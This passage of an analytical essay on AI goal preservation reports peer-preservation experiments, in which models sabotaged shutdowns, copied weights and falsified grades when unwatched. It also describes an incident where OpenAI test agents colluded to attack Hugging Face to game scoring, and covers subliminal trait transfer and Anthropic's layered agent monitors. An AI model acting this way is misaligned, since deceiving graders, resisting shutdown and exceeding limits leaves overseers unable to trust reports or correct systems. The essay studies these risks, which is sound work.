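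Here drift mainly wastes resources, since each action may look reasonable to the agent that takes it. The searching agent resembles the beam software that keeps lifting steel to a cancelled floor, except that nobody may have told the agent that its work serves no purpose. The test for an independent goal doesn't apply until somebody does.

These experiments cover long tasks and handovers from one agent to another. To learn how well goals are preserved in a longer chain, researchers would have to let each agent brief the next and then compare the last agent's goal with the first one's. They could also vary whether each agent sees the first agent's instructions or only those from the agent that created it.

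### Models that protect other models

A principal might use one AI system to grade another or to switch it off. Hudson found that language models often disabled a monitor that threatened them with shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected other models.

The researchers, at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, put each model in an invented situation where following its instructions would lead to another model being shut down. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one in which a fictional company called OpenBrain tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In others, a model has to grade the other model's work. Some models deliberately introduced errors, interfered with the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's parameters to safety.

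Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions didn't mention protecting other models (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The model had an ordinary task and learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it read while doing it.

The experiments are evidence that a model can pursue a goal that neither its principal nor any other AI gave it, and can put that goal ahead of its instructions. They don't involve one AI building another, but they are relevant to any team in which agents check each other, because a principal who relies on one agent to report another's misbehavior may not get an honest report.

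The behaviour could have several less dramatic explanations. The documents describe a relationship, and a model that has learned from human writing may continue the story as a human character would, by helping a friend. Song's account fits this explanation as well as it fits a general tendency to protect other AI systems. A model might also avoid destroying anything valuable. If models did as much to save an irreplaceable database, their behaviour would have little to do with loyalty to peers.

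A misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. *Fortune* reports that a model grading its peer would sometimes pretend to grade accurately when it believed humans were watching, and falsify the scores when it believed they weren't. A model that had misread its instructions would have no reason to behave differently when watched. The grading model could still have been playing a part in a story, since characters in stories hide things too, but the false scores would still mislead a principal who relied on them.

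### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

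OpenAI researchers themselves had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether the agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

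The agents shared an objective. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, which the designers hadn't planned. Agents given those tasks looked for a way to pass anyway, and worked together because a general method would help all of them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

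The agents' instructions made clear that only one kind of solution would count, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. This might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions, but METR did not investigate it.

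The agents kept trying to pass the test in ways they knew OpenAI had ruled out. Passing was their assigned task, so it is at least as accurate to say that they kept the goal they were given and ignored the limit on how to reach it as to say that they had a goal of their own. Testing for an independent goal would require knowing what they would have done if OpenAI had told them that their scores no longer mattered, and the incident doesn't show that.

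Some of their behaviour is hard to explain if each agent only wanted to pass its own task. Agents volunteered for experiments so that the others could learn from the results, even though a volunteer would probably fail its task if the experiment went wrong. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, since they had nearly used up their budgets or believed that their own attempts would no longer count. METR also reports that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

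One agent came to direct much of the work. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it. But it hadn't built or started any of them. It had taken over from an earlier organiser, which gave it a file of research and treated it as a successor, although the two had been running separately.

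A rule against creating uncorrectable sub-agents wouldn't have covered this case, because the organiser recruited agents that someone else had started. Armstrong had asked whether an employee or a company that an AI hires would count as its sub-agent. Agents that an AI persuades are similar, and they can be easier to find than an employee.

Recruitment sometimes failed. A comment on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cites an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. But refusals were unusual. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

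METR also had trouble delegating work. The records were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. The agents once missed a large amount of data, and another time invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A second, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the act.

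METR found no sign that its analysis agents were lying but couldn't rule it out, so the figures for the incident are best treated as estimates. The agents' tendency to adopt the viewpoint in a record also resembles the result in *Inherited Goal Drift*, though these agents were working outside a simulation and their job was to be critical.

### Traits that pass through training data

METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's research model could have influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating data to train them. Work on "subliminal learning" suggests why this might matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it did something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They then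 trained a student model on the numbers.

The numbers contain no references to cats, but the student sometimes becomes obsessed with them too. It may name the cat as its favourite animal, or start its answers with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

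*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from training the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing power by leaving a model's existing parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If this explanation is right, developers who retrain all of a student's parameters have less to worry about. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the 2026 paper concentrates on models whose parameters are public.

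The effect would still be relevant to sub-agents if this explanation were right. An AI that wanted a hundred specialised helpers would have good reason to use a cheap training method, and might train them on examples it had written itself. A principal who checked those examples for signs of trouble would see only numbers or other output from the AI.

A fondness for cats falls far short of an independent goal. The student talks about cats, but the experiments don't show that it makes plans for their sake or resists a change of subject. A separate and much more important question is whether a tendency to resist correction could pass to a student in the same way.

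The result also differs from the training failures that Salib and Hubinger worry about, in which a successor learns a goal its maker didn't have. In subliminal learning, the student becomes more like its teacher than anybody intended, which could help preserve a good trait as well as a bad one. The result applies only to AI systems that train other models. An orchestrator that starts an existing model with a written brief changes none of the model's parameters, so it can't pass on traits this way.

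### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of this work its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human. Levels AL3 to AL5 are relevant here. The share for AL3 is inferred from Anthropic's statement that AI collaborates or leads in more than 90 per cent of the work.

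| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general request, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it to use | None |

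The share at AL4 had been below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic calculated these figures itself from internal records such as messages between employees. It has an interest in how capable its models look, and others might classify the same work differently.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to Anthropic's data and staff from August to the end of October. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain.

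METR's estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

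An outside assessment is more credible than a company's own, but readers can't check this one. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

METR found that the models work mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". So no AI at Anthropic currently designs a successor and chooses its goal, as the agents in the theorems do. People decide what to build and how to train it. But if Claude writes much of the training software, its errors could affect what the next model learns, even if nobody asked it to choose a goal.

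AI agents do so much work that it is hard for people to supervise. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* cites a company report that AI agents work six hours for every hour employees work. According to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were active at a time on its most widely used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

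A second system examines the records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 as suspicious for further automatic review and sends about 50 of the most serious to humans. People therefore see roughly one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and they rely on the automatic reviewers to choose the right ones. If those reviewers are language models, Anthropic has a practical reason to find out whether the models in the peer-preservation experiments were role-playing or would also hide another model's misconduct in real use.
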